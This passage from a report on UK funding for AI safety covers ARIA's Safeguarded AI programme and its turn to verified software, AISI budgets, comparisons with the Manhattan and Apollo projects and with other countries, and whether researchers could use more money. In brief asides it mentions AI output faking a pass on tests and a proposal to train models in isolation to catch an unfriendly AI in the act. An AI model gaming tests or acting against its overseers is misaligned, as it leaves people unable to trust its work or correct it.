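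These figures are harder to reconcile than the original ones. If the surviving areas and planning grants cost their full budgets, they and the cybersecurity projects total £49.5 million. That leaves £9.5 million of the £59 million for extra work on the tools, about half of what Ammann said had moved there. ARIA may have spent less than it budgeted on the earlier work, redirected some of the £18 million again, or found money outside the programme.

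### Was cybersecurity a good bet?

ARIA, whose mission is to change what people think is possible, left verified software out of its August 2024 call for applications on the grounds that the AI community already saw it as possible and valuable. Two years later, verified software was the programme's main application.

The technique was well established. In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, verified software on real systems, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. The software included seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive after the cancellation, had led HACMS. But the effort of writing proofs grew steeply with the size of the software, so few others could do the same. Ammann is betting that AI will reduce that effort just as AI-assisted attacks make secure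 software more urgent.

The gatekeeper's main weakness is also less serious for software. A program follows rules that people wrote down, so its behaviour is far easier to model than a grid's. But the model can still leave things out. Dalrymple and colleagues noted that attackers have broken into verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. A specification may also omit the property that an attacker exploits.

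How far AI can cut that cost is still uncertain. Ammann cited a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The test involved writing software rather than proving it correct, but Dalrymple expected AI to become capable of the proofs too. In his November interview with ARIA, he suggested that AI companies could train their models on ARIA's open-source tools, because a proof must cover every case, so it is much harder to fake than a pass on a set of tests.

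If companies do train their models this way, it is less obvious why the public should pay for verified software. The strongest argument for public funding is that companies may stop at the programs that are easiest to verify. Most large systems run many tasks at once, and the later targets in Ammann's thesis include this kind of concurrent software, as well as hardware and physical control systems. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA also asks for components fit for real use, which a separate red team will attack. ARIA's money will add most if the eight projects reach these harder systems rather than repeat what companies would have done without it.

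Most of this work protects society from attacks, including those that use AI, rather than making AI systems behave better. The cancelled £18 million award was closer to the programme's original purpose. Frontier models that can find proofs would replace only part of it, because the money would also have paid for AI that builds models of physical systems for people to audit. Companies have strong commercial reasons to train AI on code, and a proof checker can immediately verify an AI's proofs, but no program can check whether a model of a power grid has left something out. If frontier AI is slow to learn to build such models, ARIA will have cut the part of its plan that companies were least likely to supply.

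## Were these sums anywhere near Manhattan scale, and were they enough?

The UK's three large commitments to AI safety between 2023 and 2025 were the Taskforce's £100 million, AISI's £66 million for 2025/26, and ARIA's £59 million. The smaller ones were the grant schemes and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. Sims reported that the laboratory received an initial £8.22 million to work with universities and the intelligence agencies on cyber resilience.

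| Commitment | £ million | Period | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taskforce | 100 | From April 2023 | Partly for adoption and procurement |
| AISI | 66 | 2025/26 | May include some of the grants below |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | 8.5 | From 2024 | Only £4 million in the first phase |
| Challenge Fund | 5 | 2025 | Offered, awards unknown |
| Alignment Project | 27 | From 2025 | At most £21 million is UK public money |
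| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | 59 | 2024 to 2027 | ARIA also backs the Alignment Project |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research | 8.2 | From 2024 | Mainly cyber resilience |

These entries add up to £274 million, but that total includes company money and may count some public money twice. The AI Security Institute separately lists £66 million a year and more than £15 million for grants, but doesn't state whether the £66 million includes the grants. ARIA's contribution to the Alignment Project may also come out of its £59 million. If AISI and ARIA paid for all the grants from their own budgets, the UK committed £225 million, excluding the laboratory. If all the grants were extra, the total is about £268 million, including the laboratory. Both figures generously count the whole £100 million as safety funding.

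The sums also cover different periods. According to its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, ARIA planned to finish its programme at the end of 2027, so its £59 million covers about four years, or £15 million a year. Adding that to AISI's budget gives £81 million for 2025/26. Treating all the grants as extra, and counting them and the laboratory in that single year, raises the figure to about £123 million, which is certainly too high but is a useful upper limit.

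### The Manhattan and Apollo comparison

The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $22 billion over five years and that of the Apollo programme at $98 billion over 14, both in 2008 dollars. Each took about 0.4 per cent of US GDP in its peak year of funding.

UK GDP is roughly £3 trillion a year, so the same share today would be

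0.004 × £3,000 billion = £12 billion.

That is about 180 times AISI's budget for 2025/26 and 150 times the £81 million. It is also well above the £8.8 billion that UKRI received that year for research in every field. Even at the £123 million ceiling, the UK was spending about 1 per cent of what Manhattan scale would require.

Other ways of measuring change the ratio but not the conclusion. Apollo's average year cost less than half as much as its peak year, so using the average would lower the yardstick to around £6 billion. Dreier's estimate of the lunar effort for the Planetary Society would raise the yardstick, because it includes supporting programmes such as Gemini and comes to $28 billion in the money of the time, against NASA's $19.4 billion for Apollo alone. The four AI security measures that HM Treasury announced in October 2026 come to £415 million of public money, excluding credits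 offered by AI companies. Even if the government spent it all in one year, that would be about 3.5 per cent of £12 billion.

The two American programmes cost so much largely because they had to build things. Nobody knew in 1942 which nuclear fuel would be practical to produce, so the Manhattan Project built plants for both uranium and plutonium, and its cost grew from an early estimate of $148 million to $2.2 billion. Saturn V rockets and two kinds of spacecraft took almost two-thirds of Apollo's budget. AISI spends mostly on staff, and other budgets cover its supercomputers. Adding the full £1.5 billion value of those machines to a single year's spending would bring the UK to only about an eighth of Manhattan scale.

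Spending far below Manhattan scale could therefore be enough if the work needs a few hundred good researchers rather than factories, while a government that spent £12 billion a year could still fail if nobody knew what to build.

### Did the UK outspend every other country?

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak told London Tech Week that with the £100 million the UK was providing "more funding to AI safety than any other government" (UK government, *PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023). That autumn he repeated the claim and now described the money as already invested, although the Taskforce was only six months old (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023).

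The UK led other countries in funding a public body dedicated to AI safety, and it still does. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2024 that most national institutes had about $10 million a year while the UK's had about £50 million, according to an article on veda.ng. Australia later committed A$29.9 million (roughly £15 million) to its own institute, according to hey.paris' *AISI international comparison*.

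AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's funding at $11 million for the 2026 financial year. AISI's £66 million is about eight times as much, or $88 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Since the American economy is nearly eight times the size of the British one, the UK was spending about 60 times as much relative to its income. Funding for all of NIST's research on AI and its measurement was also smaller than AISI's, at $55 million (about £41 million) according to members of Congress in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

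The gap may narrow. The US administration has asked for $28 million for CAISI in 2027, and in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Congress would still have to provide the money separately. But if the bill passes, CAISI, the smaller body, will have a legal basis that AISI still lacks.

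Sunak's actual claim was broader and much harder to defend, because he compared governments rather than institutes. He counted money that ministers had first earmarked for adoption, and a comparison of institutes leaves out relevant research that other governments fund under different names. For example, HACMS, the American military programme on verified software, appears in no total for AI safety, yet ARIA counts very similar work as part of Safeguarded AI. The European Union has put its effort into an AI Office that can inspect and fine companies, which a research budget doesn't capture. The UK also had little competition in 2023. Even when the Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* later compared the institutes' funding, France and Japan had not announced budgets for theirs.

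Private funders spent even less on safety research. Transformer estimates that Open Philanthropy spent about $12 million a year on technical alignment and oversight, roughly a seventh of AISI's budget. This comparison overstates AISI's lead, because AISI spends much of its money on evaluations, but the Alignment Project alone raised about three times Open Philanthropy's estimated annual spending. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading developers. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports awards of just over $5 million to 11 projects.

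All of these sums are tiny compared with what companies spend on AI itself. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of about $91 billion for 2025, much of it on data centres and servers. At that rate, it spends AISI's annual budget in under nine hours. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered the government's new AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That offer is nominally worth three years of AISI's funding, though credits cost a company less than their face value.

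The government's own priorities show a similar but milder imbalance. AISI's £240 million for the four years from 2026/27 was 12 per cent of the £2 billion set aside for the government's AI plan. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* (2025) reports that up to £500 million of this money was for a unit to back British AI companies.

### How much would be enough?

People who think the sums far too small usually start from the size of the risk. Samuel Hammond, an economist, made this case in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), which the Foundation for American Innovation published a few weeks after the Taskforce's launch. He wanted the US government to compel the leading AI companies to collaborate on safety, to build secure data centres cut off from outside networks, and to train models there that were more powerful than any company could justify commercially. Academics would get access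 to large models to study their inner workings, and the government would get computers to train models for its own use. Hammond hoped that training dangerous models early and in isolation would make it possible to "catch an unfriendly AI in the act" and learn what was coming years before companies could afford to build it.

Hammond put the price of his proposal at several billion dollars, far below Manhattan scale. Spending the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did in its peak year would have cost the United States about $110 billion in 2023. If "several" means five, the equivalent share of British GDP for Hammond's proposal is about £540 million. The UK committed £225 million to £268 million, between two-fifths and a half of that, so its spending was much closer to Hammond's proposal than to the Manhattan Project he named it after. But the UK funded quite different work. Most of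 Hammond's money would have gone on training runs and data centres, whereas AISI tests models that companies have already trained.

Hammond also acknowledged a serious risk in his plan, which is that a government that trains the most powerful models it can might create the system it fears. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety later warned that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence could backfire, according to Nolan's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). They objected to a race to build such systems rather than to safety research, but Hammond's plan would involve some of both.

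A deeper problem with the analogy is that alignment has no agreed engineering target. The Congressional Research Service found that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single clear goal, and anyone could tell when the project had reached it. Those who want a Manhattan Project for AI safety have proposed different goals, and a laboratory could achieve any one of them without achieving the others. Hammond wanted early knowledge of dangerous capabilities. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposed a "San Francisco Project" to solve the technical problem of building safe AI, though it conceded that nobody knew how to align an AI with social values. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How Trump can make AI safe* called for systems that serve American interests and preserve the country's technological lead.

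The Congressional Research Service's third case, American energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s, is a closer parallel. That programme had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and it relied on private companies rather than the government to adopt the technology it developed. It cost $118 billion over 35 years, and observers have generally judged it less successful than the other two. Some experts thought that regulation or economic incentives would do more than new technology to change what companies used. The same applies to AI safety, since a better alignment method helps only if developers use it, and AISI can't make them. Even so, the energy programme's funding peaked at 0.1 per cent of GDP, which for the UK would be £3 billion a year, about 45 times AISI's budget.

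The government defends its spending by arguing that money matters less than expertise and access. In a House of Lords debate published by Westminster Brief, a minister argued that AISI gets to test models early because developers respect it. The argument has some merit. An institute with ten times the budget but no access would have to wait for each release, and a company is more likely to share an unreleased model with people who can find its faults. But expertise costs money, because AISI has to hire from the same small group of people as the companies. Companies can also withdraw access that rests on respect, so it is a poor reason to be content with a small budget.

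Others object to how the government spent the money. Dalrymple argues that no amount of testing can rule out dangerous behaviour, which implies that a larger AISI would mostly produce better measurements of an unsolved problem. The division of funds gives this objection some force. UK public funding for the Alignment Project is less than a third of AISI's annual budget, and it has to cover projects lasting up to two years. The government also earmarked none of its extra £120 million in October 2026 for alignment. However, AISI's staff do research on alignment and control as well as evaluations, and researchers need tests to find out whether a new method works. This justifies a large testing budget but not such a small alignment budget. When the Alignment Project began, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment "under-resourced", as Greenberg reported in *UK AI Security Institute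 Launches New £15M Project*. Hogarth had used the same word for AI safety two years earlier.

### Could researchers have used more money?

The opposite worry is that £27 million was already a lot for a field with few specialists, and that more money would have funded weaker work. The best evidence is the Alignment Project's first round, in which AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. At the average grant of up to £450,000, funding the other 41 would have cost about £18 million, almost exactly the value of the award ARIA had cancelled a few months earlier.

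Reviewers examined the 41 closely, so some presumably failed on their merits. AISI did not report how many it would have funded with a larger budget, but the number was probably not zero. OpenAI said its grant only let more vetted projects receive money, which implies that good proposals were waiting for funding. Without money from OpenAI, whose products the research is about, roughly a fifth of the projects might have gone unfunded.

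Grants can also increase the supply of researchers by bringing in people from other disciplines, as well as funding those already in the field. Two of the successful applicants, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, are economists who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour. According to the AI Security Institute, they are modelling how an AI system adapts to its users over time, and whether controlling what it remembers or forgets could make it safer.

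ARIA's cancellation of its planned £18 million award is weak evidence that the field couldn't absorb more money. The reason Dalrymple gave ARIA was that many of the capabilities would soon arrive anyway, not that nobody could do the work. The cancellation is better evidence that AI progress can overtake a large, specialised project before it starts. That is a reason not to commit billions to one technical plan, but it doesn't count against many smaller grants, because a funder can stop or redirect a few of those without losing the rest.

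ARIA was already a partner in the Alignment Project when it stopped the award in November 2025. At that point, AISI had received full proposals but had not yet announced the winners. ARIA chose to put the money into its own tools instead. That may prove a good choice, but there was other safety research ARIA could have funded.

Grants alone could not have taken the UK to Manhattan scale in 2025. If AISI had funded all of the roughly 800 applications at the average rate, including those it rejected at the first stage, it would have spent about £360 million, or 3 per cent of £12 billion. Only data centres and giant training runs could have used that much money, and they would have made sense only for a government that wanted to build frontier AI itself. The evidence supports a much smaller shortfall of up to £18 million for proposals that AISI had already judged worth developing, plus the cost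 of the second round it had promised for the summer of 2026.
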